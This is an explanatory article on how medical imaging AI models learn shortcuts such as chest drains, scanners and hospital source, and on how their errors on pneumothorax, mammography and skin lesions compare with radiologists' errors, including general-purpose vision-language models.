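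As training continues, the network can still reduce its penalty a lot by learning to detect the edge of the lung, because the 200 untreated patients now have a score of 0.18 and a penalty of 1.7 each. But 200 examples are few to learn from, the sign is faint, and some of the labels are wrong. The 800 X-rays with both a drain and a pneumothorax contribute little to further learning, because their penalty is already down to 0.12 each. A network trained this way would probably detect collapsed lungs to some extent, but not well.

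Developers usually create a test set by setting aside part of the same collection, so drains are as common among its positive cases as among those in the training set. A model that relies on the drain therefore performs equally well on both sets, and the test doesn't expose the problem.

The network's use of the drain may not be a mistake. A drain is evidence that a patient has or recently had a pneumothorax, and a radiologist who sees one will look harder for remaining air. Using the drain is sensible if the task is to sort an archive. It becomes a problem when a hospital wants an alarm for new cases, because the label doesn't distinguish between the two tasks.

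### The Munich tests

The 2019 study left open the possibility that the network may have found treated pneumothoraces more easily because they were larger. Researchers at LMU University Hospital in Munich could check this because they had recorded both drains and pneumothorax size. In *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent*, Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues tested CheXNet on 6,434 X-rays of patients lying on their backs. Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues later published more detailed figures in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (2022).

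CheXNet did better on larger one-sided pneumothoraces, with an AUC of 0.722 when the air gap was under 1 cm and 0.818 when it was over 2 cm. But drains were about equally common at every size, in roughly 72% to 76% of cases, so size can't account for the effect of the drain.

The most revealing comparison was between patients who had a pneumothorax but no drain and patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. If the network relied on the lung, it should still have scored the first group higher. The AUC was 0.593 for air gaps under 1 cm, 0.483 for gaps of 1 to 2 cm, and 0.550 for gaps over 2 cm, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. So the network had no clear advantage on the largest gaps, which a doctor would find easiest to see. When the patients with a pneumothorax had drains and the others did not, the AUC was between 0.80 and 0.88.

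CheXNet seems to have responded to both the drain and the lung. Its AUC was near 0.5 when patients with a collapsed lung but no drain were compared with patients who had a drain but no collapsed lung, which suggests that the two effects roughly cancelled out. A network that detected only drains would have ranked every patient with a drain above every patient without one, so its AUC would have been close to 0.

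The overall AUC is also easy to misread. In the Munich collection, about 73% of one-sided pneumothoraces and 13% of the negative X-rays had drains, so a hypothetical model that recognized drains perfectly and ignored the lungs would have an AUC of about 0.80. That is higher than CheXNet's overall AUC of 0.765, even though the hypothetical model would miss every untreated pneumothorax.

Rudolph and colleagues also tested CheXNet on 563 X-rays of patients standing upright in the emergency department, with no tubes in the chest. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.719, while three junior doctors training in radiology reached 0.964 between them and three from other specialties reached 0.837. This is the best evidence in the drain studies that the network missed easy cases, because doctors without radiology training did clearly better on the same images. The comparison may somewhat overstate the doctors'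 advantage, because experienced radiologists at the same hospital had set the correct answers by reading the same X-rays and had also trained the junior doctors in radiology.

The comparison between drains and lungs has another weakness. Some patients with a drain who were labelled "no pneumothorax" may have had a little air left that nobody could see on the X-ray. If the network detected this air, its answer would have counted as a false alarm. But a few such cases could hardly explain why the network did no better with gaps over 2 cm.

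### Showing the network where the air is

One remedy is to label where the disease appears on the X-ray, as well as whether it is present. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) worked with the equipment maker Siemens Healthineers on networks trained on X-rays with hand-drawn outlines of the air pocket. One part of the network predicts the outline, and another uses that prediction to produce a score. If the network marks the drain instead of the air, its outline is wrong and the penalty during training increases.

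The researchers compare the problem to a model that is trained to recognize trains in photographs but learns to recognize rails instead. Outlining the trains would help even if nobody had noticed the rails. The method is attractive mainly because a hospital may not know which shortcuts its data contain.

The final version was trained on 75,067 X-rays, fewer than the 112,120 in CheXNet's collection, and all 3,993 of its positive examples had the pneumothorax outlined. On a Munich test set its AUC was 0.877, compared with 0.778 for CheXNet. Its AUC was 0.892 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.831 for those without, a much smaller gap than in the 2019 study. For air gaps over 2 cm, the overall AUC was 0.966. The drain still had some influence, mostly on the smallest pneumothoraces, many of which had been too small to outline for training.

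It is harder to say how much of this improvement came from the outlines. An intermediate version had outlines for 47% of its positive examples, but its AUC was only 0.726, worse than CheXNet's, and fell to 0.601 when no drain was present. The final version differed in several ways: every positive example had an outline, none of the positive labels came from software reading reports, and more than half of the training images came from new clinical sites, including a small share from the Munich hospital itself. Training the same network on the same images with and without the outlines would better isolate their effect.

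An easier approach is to weaken the link between drain and disease in the training data. Taylor and colleagues labeled X-rays with only a trace of air as negative, partly because this gave them more negative examples with a drain. Their two best models had AUCs of 0.94 and 0.96 on moderate and large pneumothoraces from their own hospital, but only 0.75 on ChestX-ray14. Part of the drop is because ChestX-ray14 counts pneumothoraces of every size as positive. But most positives in ChestX-ray14 also have a drain, so a model that has learned to ignore drains will score lower there than one that uses them, and a low score may partly be a good sign.

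Developers can also train the model to detect the drain as a separate finding. *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* (Tang, Seah and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial model from Annalise.ai that checks for 124 findings, including several kinds of tube. It recognized feeding tubes, breathing tubes and central venous lines almost perfectly, with AUCs above 0.99. A model that can tell a tube from a collapsed lung may be able to treat them separately, but the loss function can still reward it for using one to predict the other. Developers therefore still need to check its results separately for images with and without a drain.

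### Hospitals, scanners and ink

Networks have learned shortcuts in many other tasks. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied pneumonia detectors using X-rays from three hospital systems. The networks learned to recognize which hospital an image came from and used this to predict disease, so they performed inconsistently at new hospitals.

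Recognizing the hospital can improve a network's score when pneumonia rates differ between hospitals. Suppose a collection has 1,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals, and pneumonia appears in 30% of those from the first, which treats sicker patients, and 2% of those from the second. A network that recognized only the hospital would have an AUC of 0.76 on the combined collection but 0.50 within either hospital. Adding data from a second hospital, which developers often do to make a model more robust, can therefore create a shortcut.

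Badgeley and colleagues measured how much such background information contributed to their hip fracture model's performance. The model's AUC was 0.78 on ordinary test data and 0.76 when the intact hips came from patients of similar age and sex to those with fractures. It fell to 0.67 when the researchers also matched patients on weight, pain and recent falls. When they added hospital details, such as the scanner and how urgently the doctor had ordered the X-ray, the AUC was 0.52, no better than chance.

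The same researchers also predicted fractures from the hospital details alone, without any image, with an AUC of 0.89. Adding the image made no difference. A busy emergency department sends patients with likely fractures to particular machines with particular priority settings, and those details predicted fractures better than anything this network detected in the bone. Networks could identify the scanner model from the X-ray with an AUC of 1.00, so that information was available to them in the image.

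Yet the Adelaide hip model's AUC stayed at 0.99 in a simpler version of this test. One likely reason is that its training set included 4,861 images of fractures, compared with 572 for Badgeley and colleagues' network, which also used images of only 299 by 299 pixels. Shortcuts probably matter most when the real sign is faint and examples of it are scarce, as with pneumothorax without a drain.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams assembled training data in a hurry, often taking positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. When the data is split this way, the source can predict the label almost perfectly, so a detector can do well in training while learning very little about the lungs. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed in 2021 that detectors trained on such data relied on differences between the sources and did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

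The surgeons' ink marks that a skin cancer model picked up on, mentioned earlier, are a closer parallel to the chest drain. Doctors add both after they have recognized the problem, so a model that relies on them appears to work well on patients a doctor has already assessed but is least useful for patients nobody has examined yet.

### Commercial software in 2025 and 2026

CheXNet is now mainly of historical interest, and recent evidence on commercial products is more encouraging. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) tested Fujifilm's CXR-AID on emergency and intensive care patients at the University of Tokyo Hospital. All the patients were X-rayed lying on their backs, which makes a pneumothorax harder to see because the air collects at the front of the chest. The researchers used CT scans taken within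 six hours to determine which patients had a pneumothorax. Counting each side of the chest separately, they found 114 sides with a pneumothorax and 340 without.

The software found 97.4% of large pneumothoraces, those with an air pocket deeper than 35 mm on CT, and 44.9% of smaller ones, with a specificity of 94.3%. A doctor would expect large pneumothoraces to be easier to find, but the Munich results were flat. The difference also fits treatment needs, since doctors can often leave a pocket of 35 mm or less without a drain.

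The software missed only one large pneumothorax, a 38 mm pocket of air walled off in the upper right of the chest. Its heat map covered the area but didn't separate the air from a white patch next to it. That sounds like a hard case for anyone. The subgroup had only about 38 large pneumothoraces, though, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from 83.6% to 99.6%.

A pneumothorax that is large on CT can still be hard to see on an X-ray. Without help, three intensive care specialists found 94.4% of the large ones, but three trainees found only 71.4%. With the software's heat maps, the trainees found 88.9%, so the software helped these trainees, at least, with cases that a specialist would rarely miss.

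Nakamura and colleagues also checked whether the software detected pneumothoraces better when a chest drain was present. It found 68% of those with a drain (34 of 50) and 66% of those without (42 of 64). The scoring was fairly strict, since a heat map counted as correct only if it lay over air that the CT had confirmed. Of the 19 false alarms, ten were due to skin folds, which can look like the edge of a lung, and the researchers attributed none to a chest drain.

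This is good evidence that the software doesn't depend heavily on drains, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 percentage points lower with a drain to about 20 points higher. Drains also remove air, so the treated pneumothoraces may have been smaller and harder to see. If so, that could have cancelled out any help the software got from seeing the tube.

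The Tokyo researchers also found that patients with chronic lung disease had about three times the odds of a correct detection, even after adjusting for the depth of air at the top and bottom of the lung. Diseased lungs may simply have a more visible edge. But an unknown shortcut could also produce this kind of difference, and checking for drains would not have revealed it.

Other tests of commercial products mostly point the same way. *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs* compared software with radiologists' reports on 1,404 X-rays of injured patients, again with CT as the standard, and the software was better at identifying pneumothorax. Many injured patients have their first X-ray before anyone has put in a drain, so software that needed to see one would be unlikely to do this well. In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax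 Detection on Chest Radiographs*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a Lunit product on 125 X-rays that a radiologist had selected to include many skin folds, and found an AUC of 0.965.

The products still make mistakes, but mostly ones that doctors would recognize. RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray* describes a test of four commercial tools on 2,040 consecutive patients at Danish hospitals in 2020. The tools found 63% to 90% of pneumothoraces and did worse on small abnormalities. When they reported a pneumothorax, they were right 56% to 86% of the time, compared with 96% for radiologists. All four mistook the same skin fold for a pneumothorax, although the original radiology report had got it right. Health Imaging's *New study highlights the need to include more challenging datasets* reports that another approved product did worse on X-rays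 taken at the bedside than on those of standing patients, as human readers also do.

It is less clear whether products no longer have the drain problem or whether researchers now test them on different X-rays. Ho and colleagues analyzed their results by the size of the collapse and the presence of skin folds, but not by whether a drain was present. The X-rays of injured patients may have included few drains. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* reports AUCs of 0.940 and 0.979 for two research systems, tested on 1,071 bedside X-rays from emergency and intensive care patients. These are very good results, but an overall AUC doesn't show how a model would classify an X-ray of a patient whose lung has fully re-expanded while the drain is still in place.

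A leftover drain effect would be most likely to show in those patients. A product may have learned to recognize an untreated pneumothorax and still raise the score when it detects a tube. It would then find the dangerous cases but raise false alarms on the treated ones. This fault is much less serious than CheXNet's, but it could lead staff to ignore the product. The Munich comparison, with drains only in patients without a pneumothorax, would test for both faults at once.

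## Mammography: what models see and which cancers they miss

Oakden-Rayner found the chest drain problem by looking at errors and noticing a tube. This approach only works when a person can recognize the misleading feature. Researchers at New York University tried a more general approach with mammograms, the breast X-rays used in cancer screening. They removed one kind of information from the images and measured how much worse radiologists and networks did.

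A screening exam usually has four images, two of each breast. Radiologists check them for microcalcifications, which are white specks of calcium so small that they often have to zoom in to see them, and for soft tissue lesions. These lesions include masses, patches of dense tissue that appear in only one breast, and places where something has pulled the tissue out of shape.

### Blurring the fine detail

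Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, used 720 exams covering 1,440 breasts, 62 of them with cancer. They blurred the images with a filter that treats each image as a sum of waves. Long waves carry the broad areas of light and dark, and short waves carry sharp edges and specks. The filter multiplies the strength of each wave by

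e^(−*D*² / 2*D*₀²),

where *D* is the wave's frequency and *D*₀ is a cutoff that sets how severe the blur is. A wave at the cutoff keeps 61% of its strength, and a wave with twice that frequency keeps 14%. The researchers used nine levels, one with no blur and eight with cutoffs equivalent to wavelengths of 0.17 to 4 mm on the breast. Radiologists would probably not have noticed the three mildest, because earlier research found that they begin to see blur at about 0.4 mm.

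Ten radiologists read all 720 exams and judged whether each breast had cancer. Each radiologist saw each exam only once, at a randomly chosen level, because someone who had seen the sharp version might remember it. The researchers also trained five networks with the same design but different random starting points, and ran them on every exam at all nine levels. A second network design gave similar results.

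This left large gaps in the radiologists' data, so the researchers fitted a statistical model to each group's answers:

chance of answering "cancer" = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b* + *μ* + *γ* + *ν*.

Here *b* depends on the type of lesion, *μ* on the individual breast, and *ν* on the reader's habits with that type of lesion. The term of interest is *γ*, the effect of the blur. A negative *γ* means that blurring made readers less likely to answer "cancer". The researchers also used the fitted model to estimate how well each group's answers separated breasts with cancer from other breasts.

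Blurring hurt both the radiologists and the networks on microcalcifications, which consist almost entirely of fine detail. On soft tissue lesions, the radiologists did about as well at every level of blurring, while the networks became less confident and were worse at distinguishing the cancers. This difference disappeared when the researchers pooled the two types of lesion.

To locate the fine detail the networks used, Makino and colleagues had seven radiologists mark as many as three suspicious regions on each image in 120 of the exams. The researchers then blurred only the marked regions, only the rest of the image, or the whole image. For soft tissue lesions, blurring the rest of the image impaired the networks about as much as blurring all of it, and blurring the marked regions impaired them less. Much of the detail that affected the networks was therefore outside the regions the radiologists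 had marked as suspicious.

### From different features to different errors

The evidence about the radiologists is fairly limited because only about 30 of the cancers were soft tissue lesions. The ten radiologists therefore made only about 33 readings of these cancers at each of the nine levels. The study could have missed a moderate drop in their performance, but a large one is unlikely because their results stayed flat across all eight levels of blur.

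The networks may have done worse on blurred images because they relied on the fine detail, or because the images looked unlike their training data. To find out which, Makino and colleagues trained new networks on blurred images. These distinguished soft tissue cancers about as well as the original networks did on sharp images, so a network can learn to use coarse shapes alone. Retraining helped only slightly with microcalcifications, because the blur had destroyed the detail needed to identify them.

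So unfamiliarity with blurred images accounts for most of the networks' drop in performance on soft tissue lesions. Networks and people still differ here, because the radiologists had not trained on blurred mammograms either, yet they coped. Training only on sharp images does not teach a network to recognize masses with blurred edges, because recognizing them would not reduce its error on the training images.

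Fine detail outside the suspicious regions may be informative rather than a shortcut like the chest drain. Dense breast tissue raises the risk of cancer, for example, so the texture of the whole breast could help predict it. The experiment can't distinguish useful texture from an accidental feature of the equipment.

The study also provides little direct evidence about easy cases, because two readers can use different features and still be right about the same scans. The researchers compared each group with its own results on sharp images and deliberately did not rank radiologists against networks. They did not report whether the networks missed any cancers that all the radiologists found.

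The results do suggest looking for such errors in mammograms blurred by patient movement. A radiologist might still see a mass plainly in a blurred image that a network gives a low score. Makino and colleagues expect networks to respond to motion blur much as they responded to the filter, but they didn't test this.

A model that uses detail from all over the image can still point to the right place. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* compared a commercial model with 1,258 readers from the UK's screening program on 1,200 breasts. The model flagged 88.7% of the breasts with cancer, and its sensitivity fell to 87.5% when it also had to mark the cancer's location. The readers' sensitivity fell further, from 87.5% to 83.2%, which means they flagged the right breast but missed the location more often than the model did.

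### Cancers that one side found and the other missed

A more direct approach is to collect the cancers on which software and radiologists disagreed. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,829 mammography exams from six European centers. Radiologists had already read them for earlier studies, usually with several readers per exam. The researchers ran Lunit's commercial software on the exams and counted scores of 10% or more as positive.

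The final set contained 26 cancers, of which the AI missed 15 and humans missed 11. Fourteen radiologists from nine countries then described each cancer without knowing whether the AI or humans had missed it.

| | Missed by AI (15 cancers) | Missed by humans (11 cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Median size | 9 mm | 21 mm |
| Ratings of "very" visible | 17.1% | 26.0% |
| Ratings of "no visible lesion" | 29.0% | 15.6% |
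| Median estimated chance of cancer | 15% | 30% |

The cancers the software missed were smaller and looked less suspicious, which is the opposite of what one would expect if software often missed obvious cancers. The researchers think the radiologists had mostly overlooked the cancers they missed, whereas the software had mostly scored its missed cancers too low, sometimes only just below the threshold.

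But the selection rules make the groups hard to interpret, because they don't separate the cancers that doctors generally miss from those they generally find. A cancer counted as missed by humans if the software flagged it and at least one radiologist had not, even if every other reader had found it. A cancer counted as missed by the AI if the software did not flag it and at least one radiologist had found it.

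The number of human misses, 11, is also strangely low. The exams included 421 cancers, and a radiologist who overlooked even one in 20 would have missed about 21. A rule that needed only one miss among several readers should have produced well over 11 cases. The paper doesn't explain this, and the actual selection may have been stricter than the written rule. Ten of the 11 came from one center, in Padua, so they may reflect something about that center's images or readers.

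The size difference was statistically significant, but the difference in "very" visible ratings was not. The size result is based on one radiologist's measurements. The 14 ratings of the same cancer are not independent, and the radiologists agreed only slightly about visibility.

The 36 "very" visible ratings for cancers the AI missed are the most relevant to easy cases. The paper doesn't give ratings for each cancer, so these 36 could come from two or three cancers that nearly every radiologist found very visible, or be spread across all 15. The poor agreement suggests that they were spread out, in which case few of these cancers were easy.

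### What larger studies report

*Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024) reviewed tests of mammography software on real screening populations. It covered seven studies with 447,676 exams in total, but only three of the studies described the cancers the software had missed.

In the Spanish study, the software missed 13 cancers, all of them interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds after radiologists have passed the mammogram as normal. The software therefore flagged all 98 cancers that the radiologists found at screening. This is good evidence that it doesn't often miss easy cases, but it was used at a cautious threshold that flagged more than a quarter of all exams.

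The Norwegian study used a stricter threshold that flagged about 10% of exams. At that threshold, the software missed 99 of the 752 cancers that radiologists had found, and flagged 92 of the 205 interval cancers that they had not found. These two numbers are similar, but the second may overstate the software's benefit, because flagging 10% of exams at random would have caught about 20 of the interval cancers, and a flag doesn't prove that the software had located the tumor. Again, the cancers that the software missed tended to be smaller than the ones it found.

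The Swedish study offers the best candidates for easy cases. An early version of the software missed seven of 68 cancers, all of which radiologists had found. Six of the seven were spiculated masses, which have thin lines radiating from their edges, a classic sign of cancer. Three of the seven were 20 mm across. But all six spiculated masses were in dense breasts, where normal tissue can hide a tumor, and the review doesn't report how many radiologists would have found them obvious.

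In *Strengths and challenges of the artificial intelligence*, Mansour, Soliman and colleagues (2022) tested Lunit's software on 6,600 mammograms of dense breasts. One of their images shows a large mass in a 50-year-old woman. They call the mass obvious, but the software gave it a score below 10%. Ultrasound showed that it was a cyst. The low score was reasonable because the software estimates the chance of cancer, not how visible a mass is.

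A doctor could still take that "low" score to mean that nothing was there, and not order an ultrasound. The mass was partly hidden, and it took an ultrasound to show that it was a cyst.

Most of the cancers that the software really missed in that study were hard to see. It missed 254 of 2,169 cancers, and Mansour and colleagues attribute these misses mainly to the cancers' small size or to a density close to that of fat. Some of the others appeared only as a slightly denser area that blended into the surrounding tissue.

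### Measuring whether two readers make the same mistakes

Descriptions of missed cancers can't show whether models and doctors find the same scans difficult in general. For that, both have to read the same scans, and someone has to compare their answers one by one. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. It counts two readers as agreeing on an image if both are right or both are wrong, and then corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

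κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If two readers' accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are unrelated, their expected agreement is *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Kappa (κ) is 0 when their errors coincide only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they are wrong on exactly the same images.

If a doctor and a model are each 95% accurate, their expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. If they actually agree on 93% of scans, kappa is (0.93 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.26.

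Out of 1,000 scans, the doctor and the model each get 50 wrong, and they disagree on 70. Each is therefore wrong alone on 35, and both are wrong on 15. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only two or three scans, so shared errors are about six times as common as chance predicts. Still, kappa can be moderate even when the doctor correctly reads most of the scans the model gets wrong, here 35 of 50.

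Even those 35 scans may not be easy cases. The doctor may have been unsure about some of them or guessed correctly, and kappa for a single pair of readers doesn't measure how other doctors would have done.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to photographs of everyday objects. In one experiment, they used 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Kappa was 0.33 between two people on average, 0.07 between people and a standard network, and 0.71 between that network and another with a quite different design. The networks' errors were therefore almost unrelated to people's errors but strongly related to each other's.

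If this were true of medical images, a doctor would be a very good check on a model and a second model would be a poor one. But the altered images deliberately set shape against texture, where people and networks of that time differed most. On plain black silhouettes, the more accurate networks made errors somewhat more like people's.

### Shared errors on medical images

*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* reports on 454 women who had a second cancer, in the opposite breast from the first. On their mammograms, software and radiologists both found 205 of these second cancers and both missed 145. The software alone found 66, and the radiologists alone found 38. By the formula above, kappa is about 0.54, far higher than the 0.07 for everyday objects.

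That figure probably overstates how alike the two are. Doctors found many of these cancers with ultrasound, MRI or other methods, and some may not have been visible on the mammogram. Both would miss any such cancer, and that counts as agreement. If 100 of the 145 shared misses were invisible, kappa for the remaining 354 cancers would be only about 0.27.

The radiologists had found 38 of the 183 cancers that the software missed, about one in five. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) tested two models on cancers that both radiologists in a screening program had missed. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites that work as evidence that lesions hard for radiologists are also hard for AI.

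In the dermatology study mentioned earlier, *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, researchers trained networks of five designs to sort close-up skin photographs into eight diagnoses. All five designs got the same 823 images wrong. If each network's errors had fallen on images at random, all five would have shared about three errors at most.

Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of these images and 80 that every network had got right, without knowing the correct diagnoses. When most of them agreed on a diagnosis, it was correct 66.2% of the time for the images the networks had got right, but only 29.6% of the time for the others. They also agreed with one another less on the images the networks had got wrong.

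Poor photographs are part of the explanation. The dermatologists complained that 18 of the 270 images were blurred or otherwise inadequate, and such images were more common among those the networks had misread. Other misread images were probably just ambiguous. Both problems lie in the image, so a doctor and a network would struggle for much the same reason.

The selection favored this result, though, because an image that five different networks misread is likely to be hard for anyone, and a strange error by a single network would not have entered the set. The dermatologists' majority diagnosis was still right for 45 of the images (29.6%) that all the networks had misread, and 31 of these were melanomas, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers.

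That is probably not a list of easy cases that the networks missed, because the dermatologists often diagnosed melanoma when they were unsure. They did so in 64 of the 152 difficult images on which they reached a majority. They caught 31 of the 58 melanomas in that group, only slightly more than the roughly 24 that 64 random melanoma diagnoses would have caught.

In *Learn like a Pathologist*, Wei, Suriawinata and colleagues (2020) had seven pathologists classify 3,152 images of tissue slides from colon growths as one of two types. A network trained in the ordinary way had an AUC of 0.94 on test images where all seven agreed, 0.89 where six agreed, 0.76 where five agreed and 0.61 where only four did.

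Some of this decline was unavoidable because the correct answer was the majority vote. When the pathologists split four to three, the label itself was doubtful, and no model could match it reliably. The AUC of 0.94 on unanimous images is more informative, because these are close to easy cases by any standard. Like people, the network did better on easy images, but it still ranked about 6% of positive-negative pairs in the wrong order.

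When Wei and colleagues started training with the unanimous images and added harder ones in stages, the AUC on unanimous test images rose to 0.967. It fell to 0.961 when they added the four-to-three images at the end. The drop is small, but it suggests that training on many difficult or disputed scans could slightly weaken a model on easy ones.

### How much overlap is too much

Engineers saw the same problem in a 1986 experiment, described by Amoei and colleagues, in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same software. Over a million tests, the versions failed together much more often than expected by chance. The likely reason, according to a theory published in 1985, is that some inputs are harder than others for every program.

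One proposal, written for language models, is that hospitals sort cases into four groups before adopting an AI tool: both right, both wrong, only the clinician wrong, and only the model wrong. The same arithmetic applies to scans. In an invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong in 9.5%, the model in 7.5%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, so shared errors are about twice as common as chance predicts. Kappa for the same numbers is only 0.10, which could easily be mistaken for a sign that the errors are independent.

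This is also hard to measure. Suppose a hospital requires evidence that shared errors are no more than 1.2 times the chance level. A model whose errors were unrelated to the clinician's would pass only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases and 60% of the time with 20,000, and few hospitals have that many scans with confirmed diagnoses.

Among easy cases, the ones that only the model gets wrong matter most, and the overlap between the model's errors and doctors' errors is a poor guide to how serious those are. A model could share most of its errors with doctors and still miss a few large tumors that doctors would catch. The overlap can also change once people see the model's answers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the first reader had missed 32 of the 45 cancers that the second reader missed, but a second reader who has seen the first reader's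 result is no longer independent.

### Plain findings that radiologists miss

Doctors also miss things that seem obvious. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched five chest CT scans for lung nodules, small round spots that may be cancer. Each scan had 100 to 500 images and about ten nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. It was 48 times the size of an average nodule and faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the 24 radiologists didn't report it, though eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

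Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something plainly visible while concentrating on something else. The radiologists were looking for small bright spots, and the gorilla was large and dark. A nodule detector would also have missed the gorilla, but for a different reason, since its training labels would not have included gorillas.

The effect extends beyond gorillas. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found five papers on the effect in radiology, and the unexpected objects included a large breast mass. Training doesn't necessarily protect against it. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in fingerprints and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss the gorilla when it was large. They see this as a by-product of experts learning to filter out whatever is irrelevant to the task.

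*The Limits of Computer Vision, and of Our Own* (McDonough, 2024) puts radiologists' error rate at about 4% of all images and up to 30% of abnormal ones, and reports that it has changed little since the 1940s. A second radiologist would not catch every error. For two of the 24 radiologists picked at random, the chance that neither had reported the gorilla is 69%.

The gorilla was not an easy case by the definition used here, because most of the qualified readers missed it. It was obvious only to someone who knew it was there. Likewise, a tumor or fracture that a doctor or model missed may seem obvious to a reviewer only because the reviewer already knows the diagnosis.

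*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) examines 46 interval cancers from a Norwegian trial of about 31,000 women. The trial used tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in thin layers. Three radiologists reviewed the screening images, knowing where each tumor was later found. They judged that eight of the cancers had been obvious at screening, even though two radiologists had read every exam at the time.

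A version of Transpara released after the trial marked five of the eight in the right place. It marked the wrong place in two others, including a visible mass that later proved to be an 18 mm invasive cancer, and gave the eighth a low score.

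## General-purpose AI models reading scans

The diagnostic models in the earlier cases each look for a fixed set of findings on one kind of image. A general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, takes almost any image with a question in plain language and writes an answer. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) surveyed ten radiologists and trainees and found that they often used such models on difficult scans. Developers have also made medical versions, such as Lingshu and Google's MedGemma, by training general-purpose models further on medical images.

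### How the image reaches the language model

An image encoder, which is a neural network, first converts the scan into vectors, or lists of numbers. A language model then processes these vectors along with the question. It calculates a probability for each possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

This design allows mistakes that a diagnostic model can't make. The encoder may leave out detail that the language model can't recover. The language model may rely more on the wording of the question or the patient's history than on the image. Because the software usually picks words with some randomness, the same scan can get different answers on different runs, whereas a diagnostic model normally gives an image the same score every time.

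Many encoders are trained to match each image in a batch to its caption. Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues (2024) point out in *MediConfusion* that this is too easy when the images are very different. An encoder can match a knee X-ray and a brain MRI to their captions without detecting whether the knee is broken.

To find out how much this matters, they searched about 80,000 radiology images for pairs that looked different but that a medical encoder, BiomedCLIP, represented almost identically. A pair qualified if BiomedCLIP gave it a similarity of at least 0.9 and DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images alone and keeps more visual detail, gave it at most 0.75. GPT-4 used the captions to write a question for each pair, with two possible answers, each correct for one of the images. A radiologist then revised the questions and discarded the poor ones, leaving 176 pairs.

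Random guessing gets both images in a pair right 25% of the time. Of 13 models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash did better, with 29.5%. GPT-4o scored 18.75%. It gave the same answer to both images in 132 of the 176 pairs, which guarantees one right answer and one wrong one. It did fairly well in the other 44 pairs, getting both images right in 33 and both wrong in 11. Its low score therefore came mostly from failing to distinguish the images.

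All of these models are now out of date, and the test is weaker evidence about easy cases than it seems. Sepehri and colleagues describe the paired images as clearly distinct to medical experts, but no doctors took the test. A radiologist may see at once that two images differ and still find it hard to answer some of the questions, such as whether a heart artery is narrowed or completely blocked. Other questions, such as which part of the spine an image shows, should be easy for any radiologist.

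Newer encoders still don't group scans the way radiologists do. For *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a radiologist chose which of two chest X-rays was clinically more similar to a third, for 300 sets of three. Eighteen public models made the same choice as the radiologist 43% to 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. A second radiologist agreed with the first on 73 of 100 sets.

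### Collapsed lungs that the models denied

The encoder isn't always the cause of these failures. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) tested five models with publicly available weights on 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. On the 432 X-rays with a pneumothorax, Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision answered "no" every time. MedGemma found 38% of these cases and Lingshu 67%.

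These X-rays came from ChestX-ray14, where many patients with a pneumothorax already have a drain. The researchers therefore repeated the test on a collection in which radiologists had outlined the air. Qwen and HuatuoGPT again found none of the 432 cases, including the 144 with the largest outlined areas. Many of those 144 were probably easy, although the study had no doctors read them for comparison. The models' explanations sounded like a radiologist's and expressed no doubt. HuatuoGPT, for example, described well-expanded lungs with no air outside their boundaries.

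Kale and Bajwa then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a finding from a model's internal numbers. The probe could detect pneumothorax even from the internal numbers of the models that never reported one. So at least some of the information passed through the encoder without changing the answer. Qwen gave "yes" an average probability of only 3% on the X-rays with a pneumothorax.

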